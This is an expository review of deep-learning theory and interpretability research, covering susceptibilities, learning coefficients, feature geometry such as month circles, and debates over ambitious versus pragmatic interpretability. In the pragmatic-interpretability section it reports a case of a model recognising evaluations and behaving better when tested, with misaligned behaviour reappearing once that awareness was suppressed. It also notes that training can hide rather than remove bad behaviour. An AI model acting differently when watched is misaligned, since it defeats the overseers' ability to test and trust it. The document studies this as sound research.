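Baker and colleagues can also calculate a susceptibility for a single token. Suppose three samples of a head's weights raise the overall loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the loss on the token exceeds the overall loss by 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The covariance is 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.02, so χ = −0.02. Changes that damage the head also make this token harder to predict, which suggests that the head supports the prediction. After subtracting each head's average over tokens, they read negative values as support for a token and positive values as suppression.

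They calculated these values for the heads of a two-layer, 3-million-parameter model, using 20,000 tokens from each of several collections of text. The result is a table with a row for each token and a column for each head. They then analysed each layer separately with principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a table.

| Component | Share of variance, first and second layer | Interpretation |
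|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% and 99.14% | All heads respond alike, mainly to where words start and end |
| Second | 1.83% and 0.39% | Separates the heads of the induction circuit from all the others |
| Third | 0.73% and 0.11% | Partly matches the heads that close brackets |

The second component picked out the induction circuit in all four models that Baker and colleagues trained from different random seeds, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the component accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variance in either layer, and earlier work had already identified the circuit. Without that earlier work, there would have been less reason to trust such a small effect. The evidence for the third component is weaker, since only three of the five heads on its positive side were known bracket heads.

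*Patterning* (2026) provides a stronger test by using susceptibilities to choose an intervention. Reweighting training tokens according to the second component sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit. The component therefore contains information about how to change training, as well as which heads belong together. The method's justification assumes that gradient descent finds solutions favoured by Bayesian learning, but the experiment tests the effect on an ordinary training run.

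### Susceptibilities in larger models

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters. They calculated the responses of its heads to 780,000 tokens in context and sorted tokens with similar responses into 510 groups. Asterisks used for multiplication and for formatting fell into different groups, while "will", "must" and "should" after a subject fell into the same group. By contrast, when Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens by their gradients, most groups contained predictions of a single token.

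Gordon and colleagues found a matching sparse autoencoder feature in Pythia-70M for 259 of the 510 groups. They caution against reading much into this figure, because a token belongs to only one group but can activate several features. The matches support the view that the groups reflect patterns the model has learned, but they don't show that the remaining groups are new discoveries or which computation underlies any of the groups.

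The groups from Pythia-14M also stayed together when Gordon and colleagues recalculated the responses in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when the researchers searched the larger models directly, they found fewer groups, between 241 and 358. Larger models presumably recognise more patterns, so the decrease suggests that the method misses many of them. Possible reasons include noisier distances between responses and the difficulty of sampling in more dimensions.

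*Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies sampling to a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, which has about 9 billion parameters. It uses susceptibilities to reduce biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers. This practical goal is different from recovering a circuit.

### A comparison with an independently found circuit

Most of this work comes from researchers at one organisation, Timaeus, but Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested the link between geometry and circuits in Pythia-1B, using copies of the model saved at 154 points in training. The model had to predict the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. They first identified a circuit of 26 heads and neuron layers using interventions alone. Removing the directions these parts used to track open brackets cut accuracy from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, while removing random directions had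 almost no effect.

They then estimated the learning coefficient separately for each of the model's 144 heads and neuron layers. At the end of training, the ranking of these parts by this estimate had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by the effect of ablation. On more natural text containing brackets, the correlation was only 0.16. They hadn't identified a circuit for that text, but anyone looking for an unknown circuit would be in the same position.

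The timing of changes was even less useful for locating parts. Ji and colleagues measured the total curvature of the model's predictions as each part's weights change. Between successive copies of the model, changes in this curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of ablating the same part. The correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced that part's ablation effect with the median over all parts, so the agreement mostly reflects a trend across the whole model.

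A more specific measure was how strongly the predictions respond to slightly scaling a part's output. Changes in this response correlated at 0.97 with changes in the effect of ablation. This success is less surprising, because slightly scaling an output is close to mild ablation.

Redundancy among heads also caused problems for the curvature measurement. Ablating the eight first-layer heads together did much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Over training, the sum of their curvatures followed the sum of the separate effects but had almost no relationship with the joint effect. Measuring parts one at a time can therefore miss a role they share, just as ablating the name movers in GPT-2 small one by one can.

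Ji and colleagues also found that the usual sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. When they increased γ enough to prevent this, the samples reflected little besides the γ term, so they used a different method that kept the predictions nearly unchanged. In the region this method sampled, terms beyond the curvature typically changed the estimate by only about 0.03 per cent. The distinction between w² and w⁴, one of the main reasons to prefer the learning coefficient to the Hessian, therefore made almost no difference. These results come from one model and one artificial task, so they may not apply to the smaller models that Hoogland and Baker and their colleagues studied.

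### Renormalisation as a research programme

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different part of statistical physics called renormalisation, a family of methods for working out which details of a system matter at larger scales. A physicist averages over the finest details, rescales what remains and repeats the process. Quantities that grow under repetition are called relevant, and those that shrink are called irrelevant. If one quantity doubles at every step and another halves, after ten steps the first is 1,024 times its original size and the second is 1/1,024 of its original size, so the physicist can usually ignore the second.

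Greenspan and colleagues want interpretability tools that find a natural scale for grouping a network's features, identify the features that matter at that scale, and put an upper limit on the error from ignoring the rest. This limit would be valuable because current circuit methods usually can't determine how much error the omitted parts could cause.

So far, this is a research agenda supported by analogies and scattered results. For example, a larger sparse autoencoder may split a feature for scientists into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, much as finer resolution separates things that had looked identical. Similarly, a diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in steps, so broad shapes appear before fine details. Both examples have a recognisable scale, but neither provides a bound on what can safely be ignored.

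Greenspan and colleagues distinguish how a network discards detail from how an interpretability tool does. They acknowledge that the second has been studied much less, and they don't claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict physical sense. The main unsolved problem is how to choose the scale. Particles have distances and energies, but for a language model the candidates include context length and the eigenvalues of a kernel, which need not agree. A poor choice could average away a circuit that is rarely active but controls an important behaviour, and a worst-case guarantee would have to cover such circuits.

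## Deriving the geometry of features from the statistics of data

Learning coefficients and susceptibilities are measurements of a trained network. Some theorists instead try to calculate part of a network's internal structure from the statistics of its training data, and their best-studied example is the calendar.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features that need more than one direction. They expected an autoencoder to represent a two-dimensional feature with many similar directions, because it keeps few features active at once. They grouped directions with high cosine similarity and plotted the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, one group's plot showed the seven days of the week around a circle in calendar order. Two other groups gave similar circles for the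 twelve months and the years of the 20th century. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for days and months. A circle is not necessary for telling the months apart, since twelve directions at right angles would also distinguish them.

### Why twelve months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle from how often words occur near each other. They start with word embeddings, simple models that give each word one vector regardless of context. Training such a model approximately factorises a matrix M with a row and a column for every word. Its entries are

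Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

where Pᵢ is the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding i and j close together. The entry is zero for unrelated words, and about 0.67 for words that occur together twice as often as chance would predict. Each coordinate of the word vectors is an eigenvector of M, scaled by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue.

The main assumption is a symmetry in which the entry for two months depends only on the number of months between them, so January and March have the same entry as June and August. Each row of the 12 × 12 table is therefore the row above it shifted by one place, wrapping around at the end. This makes the table a circulant matrix, whose eigenvectors are waves.

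To see why, give month j the value cos(θj), with θ = 2πk/12, so that the wave repeats k times a year. Multiplying by the matrix adds up the values d months ahead and d months back, and

cos(θ(j + d)) + cos(θ(j − d)) = 2cos(θd) cos(θj)

The factor 2cos(θd) is the same for every month, so the result is the original wave multiplied by a constant. That constant is the eigenvalue:

λₖ = c(0) + 2 Σ c(d) cos(2πkd/12) + c(6) cos(πk)

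where the sum runs from d = 1 to 5. A sine wave has the same eigenvalue, so the waves with k from 1 to 5 come in pairs. The pair with k = 1 gives month j coordinates proportional to

(cos(2πj/12), sin(2πj/12))

which are twelve points on a circle, 30 degrees apart.

Symmetry alone doesn't make this the leading pair. That depends on how c(d) falls with distance. Suppose that it starts at c(0) = 1 and halves with each extra month. After subtracting the average of the twelve vectors, which removes the constant wave, the variation divides up as follows:

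| Repeats per year, k | Eigenvalue | Share of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.36 | 8% |
| 6 (one wave, not a pair) | 0.33 | 4% |

A plot of the two strongest directions therefore shows a circle. Adding a third direction bends the circle into a saddle, because the next strongest waves repeat twice a year. If months instead occurred most often with months half a year away, the symmetry would still hold, but a different wave would be strongest.

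### Comparison with trained models

Karkada and colleagues measured co-occurrence in about 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. The symmetry held well for months, and co-occurrence decayed roughly exponentially with distance. They estimated the decay rate from the word counts, not from the vectors they wanted to predict. For the years 1700 to 2020, which don't wrap around, the theory predicts an open, rippled curve instead of a circle.

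Both shapes appeared in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model. For the word embeddings, the theory also predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, though usually not their absolute size. The proof covers only word embeddings, so the match with Gemma is an empirical finding.

Some of the departures make sense. The word embedding for "May" is out of place because "may" is also a verb, but Gemma's representation of the word moved towards the circle when the prompt made clear that it meant the month. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, about which Wikipedia has many articles. Because Gemma processes each digit as a separate token, it also has similar activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935, which word co-occurrence doesn't predict.

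In a more demanding test, Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry of M to zero, as if the months were unrelated. The months still formed a circle in 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In a smaller calculation, ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The seasonal eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, so changing the 144 month–month entries hardly affects the corresponding eigenvectors. The position of "June" therefore depends on many words together rather than on any single pair.

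The same reasoning works for other symmetries. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) use it in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* to derive the spherical arrangement that researchers had found in large language models' representations of celestial objects.

### Interference that helps

In the standard picture of superposition, overlap between features causes errors, so features should spread out as far as possible. Elhage and colleagues had noticed that correlated features instead sit side by side when there isn't room to put them at right angles. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied this with realistic correlations in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained small autoencoders to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words occurred in a stretch of Wikipedia text.

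"Christmas" is more likely to be present when "December" is, so overlap between their directions helps to reconstruct "Christmas". The months formed a circle, with seasonal words near the months they accompany. If all twelve months occur together, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel, which prevents a false positive.

Whether features form a circle also depends on how many dimensions the network has. Given twelve artificial features with cyclic correlations, autoencoders with fewer than six dimensions arranged them in a circle. Those with six to ten dimensions used pairs of opposite directions, and those with twelve gave each feature its own direction. Weight decay favours the overlapping arrangement, which needs smaller weights.

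Circles can also form without correlations in the data. In modular addition, each pair of numbers occurs only once, so the inputs are uncorrelated, but networks still form circles because they compute with sines and cosines. Prieto and colleagues found a similar case with maps. They trained a network to output the direction from one US city to another, then fitted a linear readout of the coordinates on some of the cities. The readout predicted the coordinates of the remaining cities with an R² of 0.98. A circle or a map in the activations could therefore reflect either the statistics of the data or what a computation requires.

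### Beliefs about a hidden process

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, derive a geometry from what an ideal predictor has to keep track of. Their data come from hidden Markov models, processes that emit a token each time they move from one hidden state to another. An observer who knows the rules but can't see the state can hold a belief η, a list of probabilities for the states. After token x, the belief becomes

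η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Entry (i, j) of T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One example is a sequence that repeats a fixed 0, a fixed 1 and a random bit forever. The observer doesn't know where in the cycle the sequence starts.

| Tokens seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random bit is next | Chance that the next token is 0 |
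|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next token, but the beliefs behind them differ. If the next token is 0, the one after it must be 1 in the third row and 0 in the fourth. A good predictor therefore has to distinguish the two cases.

When a process has three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle. For another process, called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3's output and fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional activations to the beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, even when the map was fitted on a fifth of the data and tested on the rest. The pattern collapsed when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, so the map wasn't just forcing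 arbitrary activations into the expected shape.

In Mess3, different beliefs also give different next-token predictions, so the fractal could reflect either. A third process, which emits two random bits and then their XOR, can distinguish the two because many of its 36 possible beliefs give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The full geometry appeared only in the combined activations of all layers and not in the final layer alone, which is reasonable because the final layer is used only to predict the next token.

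No two tokens in this third process are correlated, so a theory based on pairwise correlations, like that of Karkada and colleagues, cannot predict the geometry. The belief-state account covers such cases, but it requires knowing the hidden process. Shai and colleagues knew it because they had chosen it, but nobody knows the corresponding process for English.

### Which statistics a network learns first

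A large language model can learn much more than which words occur together, so it's surprising that pair statistics predict its geometry. One possible reason is that networks learn these statistics early. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) conjectured that classifiers use low-order statistics of their inputs first and higher-order ones later. First-order statistics are averages, second-order ones are correlations between pairs, and third-order ones involve three quantities at once, such as two bits and their XOR.

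The simplest case is a single artificial neuron that separates two classes with a straight line. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes how this line rotates during training as the neuron takes account of more statistics. Statistics beyond averages and pair correlations, starting at third order, improve the line, although it stays straight.

Belrose and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested Pythia language models on sequences that follow the statistics of n-grams (runs of n tokens). When n was small, the loss fell and then rose again during part of training. They speculate that all the models learn these simple statistics first, that more sophisticated features later eclipse them, and that larger models retain more of the simple statistics.

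Later work supports this. Edelman and colleagues' transformers counted letters before they learned which letter follows which. Karkada and colleagues cite *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) and two other studies as showing that language models learn low-order correlations between tokens before higher-order ones. On this view, the network first arranges words by their pair statistics, then builds its later circuits on that arrangement. The arrangement may not survive further training, particularly if later features can eclipse it, but comparisons such as the one with Gemma provide evidence that it does.

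### Whether shared data lead to shared representations

If the data determine the geometry, networks trained separately on the same data should have similar geometry. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) supports this for small models. It compares the angles between class directions in ten networks with six classes and two dimensions. The average correlation of these angles between networks was 0.92 when the inputs were correlated throughout, but only 0.18 when they were uncorrelated.

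In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the much broader Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that different models converge on a shared representation of the world. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes their main measure, which compares two models. For each input, the measure finds the k inputs with the most similar representations in each model, then calculates what share of these neighbours the models have in common. This share tends to rise with model size.

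The measure ignores how far away the neighbours are. For example, points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line have the same nearest neighbours as points at 0, 1 and 100. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected several measures for the similarity expected by chance. The trend with model size remained for shared neighbours but largely disappeared for several measures that compare the geometry more fully. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 204 pairs of models. When the comparison also required distances to agree closely, the alignment fell to between 5 and 6 per cent of its level without that requirement.

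The calendar calculation shows how this could happen. With enough dimensions, the squared distance between two months is 2(c(0) − c(d)), so any c(d) that falls steadily gives each month the same nearest neighbours. If c(d) halves with each month of separation, adjacent months are 71 per cent as far apart as opposite ones. If it falls by 10 per cent, they are 46 per cent as far apart. Two models trained on different texts could therefore agree on the order of the months and disagree on the distances. Whether this explains the results for large models is unknown. *From Plato to Aristotle* counts four studies that reach conflicting conclusions about the same models because their criteria differ, so a claim of convergence means little unless it specifies the measure used.

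### Whether the network uses the circle

GPT-2 has circles for days and months but can't do much with them. Engels and colleagues gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is":

| Model | Weekday problems solved, out of 49 | Month problems solved, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

To test whether the two better models used their circles, the researchers moved the activation for the named day or month to another position on the circle and replaced the rest of that activation with its average. In early layers, this usually changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt naming the other day or month. Later layers therefore get the named day or month from the circle.

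For weekdays, the circle seems to be seven separate states in calendar order, so the points between them may not mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shift the activation slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. An equally large move off the circle, along the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

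Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It doesn't move around the circle, as small transformers trained on modular addition do. When they patched the intermediate result into an ordinary addition prompt, the model usually gave the corresponding number, sometimes with 100 added, and never gave a month. The sum forms in layer 18 at the last token, where they could not yet find a circle for the answer. Computing it involves 28 neurons that the model also uses for ordinary addition, and waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 12.

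This is compatible with the intervention by Engels and colleagues, who changed the activation at the word for the month, before the addition. The co-occurrence theory predicts the same circle whether Llama rotates it, converts it to a number or ignores it, so researchers had to change the activations to find out which of these Llama does.

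## Whether one level of explanation can replace the other

Word statistics predict that the months form a circle, but it took interventions on Llama's activations to show that the model adds ordinary numbers instead of moving around that circle. Researchers still disagree about whether statistical and circuit-level explanations are both worth pursuing. Some doubt that a mathematical theory of training will ever explain much about large language models, and others doubt that anyone can explain such models part by part.

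### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues think deep learning needs study at three levels, with learning mechanics as its physics, research on features and circuits as its biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals as its psychology. They don't expect the physics to replace the biology, because they consider learning mechanics too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, Jamie Simon made a similar point about brains, saying that it is very difficult to explain thought from quantum physics alone but impossible to explain why neurons fire without atomic physics.

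Simon and colleagues expect training theory and circuit research to help each other. Circuit researchers commonly assume that features are directions in activation space, that a behaviour depends on a small subset of components, that each feature matters for only a few inputs, and that complex computations combine simpler ones. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold. It could also explain how circuits form, much as evolution explains why organisms have the parts they do. In return, circuit researchers give theorists well-described phenomena to explain.

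So far, circuit research has helped theory more often than the reverse. Reddy's model of induction heads, the derivations of Fourier features and the calendar calculation all came after circuit researchers had described the phenomena involved. One example of theory helping circuit research is the circuit that Wang, Hoogland and colleagues found by tracking learning coefficients, in a model with only 16 attention heads.

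A network's loss or sharpness summarises all its weights, so these quantities are coarser than a circuit diagram. The comparison with physics is misleading in this respect, because physics describes smaller things than biology does. A biologist can hope to derive some of a cell's behaviour from its molecules, but nobody could derive a circuit from a loss value, because averaging has removed the information. A theory of training is more like a theory of evolution, since it explains how a network came to have its parts.

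### How useful the theory has been

*Quick Paper Review*, posted on the Alignment Forum in April 2026, is sceptical of the whole programme. The reviewer isn't convinced by Simon and colleagues that a future theory will exist, be broad or be useful, but thinks they argue best for its existence. The reviewer argues that most of the work so far derives facts that experimenters already knew. The main exception is the rules for transferring hyperparameters from small models to large ones, but the reviewer thinks engineers could have found these by experiment or with a simple toy model. After talking to engineers, the reviewer also concluded that academic theory had not helped them in practice with language models.

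Simon, by contrast, told Imbue that developers used hyperparameter transfer a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that it now shapes how they think about scaling up models. Neither side gives figures for the compute or tuning that theory has saved, so it's hard to tell how much they disagree.

Simon and colleagues anticipated the complaint about usefulness. They expect a theory of a whole language model to take a long time, and meanwhile they offer "local theories" of particular pieces, each of which can help with one decision without explaining the model. Their examples include scaling laws, rules for setting hyperparameters, new optimisers, and methods that use the neural tangent kernel to trace a model's output back to its training data.

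Simon and colleagues also see the study of hyperparameters as a way to simplify the theory. Once theorists know exactly what a setting does, they can put its effect into the equations instead of treating it as a separate complication. For example, in training that uses the full dataset at every step, they can replace the oscillations caused by a large learning rate with a penalty on curvature. Simon and colleagues list as an open question whether theorists can eliminate every hyperparameter this way.

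Local theories reasonably answer the charge of uselessness, but they don't meet the reviewer's other objection. Learning mechanics isn't meant to recover the algorithm of any particular network, so nobody could use it to audit a model for hidden behaviour. Simon and colleagues largely agree, since they leave that job to interpretability. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a theory with this gap should be called a theory of deep learning. Simon and colleagues also expect their theory to break down in many small or handcrafted networks, the kind where circuit explanations have worked best.

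Three days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, the reviewer partly retracted the criticism. The reviewer had credited hyperparameter transfer to one brilliant researcher, Greg Yang, but then learned that it grew out of earlier research on how signals pass through networks with random weights. The reviewer thought this tradition deserved more credit because its results build on one another and experiments have confirmed its predictions. The reviewer still considered the strong claim far from established. That claim requires a theory that explains why networks with more parameters than they need generalise, why particular architectures work and which features networks learn.

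In the discussion that followed, one commenter suggested that singular learning theory already explains generalisation. Others replied that it concerns Bayesian learning, not gradient descent. One of them added that it shows that very large models need not generalise poorly, but doesn't explain why they generalise well.

### Whether the missing theory is about data

A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* argued instead that the theory of learning is already sophisticated, so its weak connection to the most advanced language models suggests that the missing complexity is in the data. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled way to work this out from the three tasks' loss functions alone. A theory of data would identify what tasks have in common and so explain why training on one helps with another.

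The reviewer replied that this lesson is not new. The random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues had already shown in 2016 that a theory of generalisation must account for what the network is learning. Data alone can't explain generalisation either, because a rock doesn't generalise however much data it gets. If theories of learning have produced few practical results, the reviewer saw no reason to assume that a theory of data would produce more.

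Simon and colleagues think both levels of explanation are necessary, and experiments support this view. Cagnetta and colleagues predicted scaling exponents fairly well from statistics of the text. But Chan and colleagues trained transformers and recurrent networks on the same data, and only the transformers learned in context. Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers that had learned the same addition table by different algorithms, the Clock and the Pizza. Someone who understood only the data couldn't have predicted either difference.

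### The argument from complex systems

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that AI researchers should start with a network's collective behaviour rather than its circuits. Scientists usually start this way with complex systems, which have huge numbers of parts with weak nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.

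Circuit researchers want an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, but the weights of a leading model fill terabytes. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore doubt that anyone could distil such a model's behaviour into about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which would be about a billion times smaller than the model. If this were possible, they argue, engineers might also be able to build a far smaller model that did the same job.

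This is a good argument against explaining a whole language model in a paragraph, but it applies less to single behaviours. Nanda and colleagues described their modular addition network in three steps, although it has many weights. As the argument from size would suggest, one line of ordinary code could replace that network. A large network can therefore have a short description when its task is simple. Researchers have to find out case by case how much of a language model's behaviour is like this, and Llama3-8B's arithmetic, which uses about 3,200 neurons for each operation, is a discouraging example.

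Hendrycks and Hiscott also warn that short explanations leave out unusual cases, which is where dangerous failures often occur. This is a serious problem for using circuits to guarantee safety, and at least as serious for explanations based on averages.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record, calling the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. By contrast, Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, thought the number of success stories was rising fast. Hendrycks and Hiscott don't discuss one success, an experiment in which Lindsey and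 colleagues correctly predicted the effect of swapping Texas features for California ones, though this isn't the kind of practical benefit the two critics want.

Their alternative is representation engineering, in which researchers look for a pattern of activity across many neurons that corresponds to a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it. Hendrycks and Hiscott report using this method to make models more honest, more resistant to attack and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects. Such a pattern is a direction in the activation space of one particular network, which is how circuit researchers usually model a feature, so the method isn't a macroscopic account even though they call it "top-down". Representation engineers don't try to trace how the network computes the pattern. Their method can replace circuit analysis when the aim is to change behaviour, but it doesn't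 explain why the change works.

Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers, and infer that individual components offer far less insight than the organisation between them. But redundancy could produce the same result, and circuit researchers can explain redundancy, even though it makes circuits harder to find. Wang and colleagues, for example, discovered the backup heads in GPT-2 small by examining individual heads.

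A reader who commented on the essay suggested that the two approaches can be connected. The reader's group studied a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. Of the 15 features they examined at one layer, 13 had almost no effect when removed individually. But the group also found five clusters of features that tended to be active together, and three of these clusters had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. A comment is weak evidence, but the result fits the suspicion that single features are often too small a unit of explanation.

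### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Circuit researchers have also disagreed among themselves. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had given up the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, who had earlier worked out the Fourier circuit for modular addition, explained the change in a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

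The team was disappointed with progress on the ambitious approach, including its own progress. Sparse features still reconstruct activations with significant errors, and ablation results are hard to interpret because networks compensate for the missing parts. Newer models also reason at length in text and use outside tools, so their behaviour depends on much more than one pass through the network. The team now measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for a longer-term safety goal.

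Its main example concerns Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the company's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising that it was being tested. Anthropic researchers found a direction for this recognition by comparing the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

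They did this without knowing how the model recognises a test, which supports the view that partial understanding can be enough. Not knowing this also makes the 8 per cent harder to interpret. Google DeepMind acknowledges that it's difficult to check in such experiments whether the model lost its awareness of the test or the intervention had some other effect.

The team describes a similar experience with sparse autoencoders, which took up much of its work in 2024. It had tried to reduce their reconstruction error while keeping few features active, but couldn't tell how much a lower error mattered. Proxy tasks were more informative. The team expected classifiers built from sparse features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but for the most part they didn't. Autoencoders remained useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. The team considers ambitious research one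 bet among several and wants to judge it by results on tasks.

Leo Gao, whose group at OpenAI trained the sparse networks with 12-node circuits, defends the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information and can mislead, while a proper debugger exposes several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones, and argues that researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

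Gao thinks researchers can measure progress towards full understanding. They could write an explanation of when each feature is active, replace the real activations with ones predicted from the explanation, and see how much worse the network performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest such tests researchers can devise. Gao takes this to mean the field has plenty of room to improve, but it also shows how far away full understanding is.

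Gao also compares his group's circuits with the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found. Each of those heads has 64 channels, so the circuit has 1,664 channels, and it leaves out the ordinary neurons. Gao's group used about half a dozen channels and neurons to explain behaviours that he considers roughly as complex, but in networks that it had trained to be simple. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that researchers can extend the techniques to existing models.

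One commenter on Gao's post objected that people can't fully understand a model. To be certain of the answer to any question about it, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could change the answer, which would require holding all the model's detail in mind. The commenter added that if ambitious researchers settle for good but fallible arguments, it's unclear how they differ from pragmatic ones.

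Another commenter saw a limit to the pragmatic approach. If developers find a signal of bad behaviour and train the model until the signal disappears, the training may have removed the behaviour or only made it harder to detect. A researcher who understood the mechanism would have a better chance of telling which had happened. This is the best practical reason for wanting a circuit-level explanation when a steering direction already works.

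### What counts as an explanation

Some of these disputes come from different ideas of what an explanation is. Carl Craver argues in *Explaining the Brain* (2007) that scientists explain a phenomenon by describing the parts that produce it, what those parts do and how they fit together. On his account, a part is relevant if changing it changes the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole also changes the part. In a neural network, researchers can test the first condition by ablating a part, such as an attention head, and the second by comparing what that part does when the network performs a task with what it does otherwise.

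Craver also distinguishes an account of how something actually works from an account of how it could work, and from a sketch, which has gaps. By this standard, the circuit of Wang and colleagues is a sketch, because it doesn't cover what the ordinary neurons contribute. A linear network that shows something like grokking gives an account of how grokking could happen in a transformer.

In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), Robert Batterman and Collin Rice defend explanations that don't describe a system's real parts. One of their examples is a simulated fluid whose particles hop between points on a grid according to a few simple rules. Water molecules don't behave like this, but on a large scale the simulation flows like a real fluid. Batterman and Rice think the explanation comes from showing why the differences between the simulated particles and real molecules don't affect the flow, not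 from the resemblance alone.

That standard is hard for learning mechanics to meet. Jacot and colleagues met it for very wide networks by proving that the kernel is the same whichever random weights the network starts with. But many solvable models only resemble the networks they are meant to explain. For example, Saxe and colleagues found that nonlinear networks followed curves calculated for linear ones, but they had no argument that the nonlinearity doesn't matter.

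Simon and colleagues relate their three sciences to the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which distinguish what a system computes, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out that procedure. For modular addition, the network computes the remainder of a sum. Its procedure may be the Clock or the Pizza, and particular neurons and attention heads carry it out.

Simon and colleagues place learning mechanics roughly at Marr's level of the physical parts, circuit research at the level of procedures, and behavioural study at the level of what the system computes. The match is loose because Marr's levels all describe a finished system, while learning mechanics is mainly about how the system came to exist. Someone could describe a network completely at all three levels and still not know why training produced the Clock.

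### Knowing every part

Researchers already have every weight in a network and still don't understand it, but they might understand it if they knew what every part computes.

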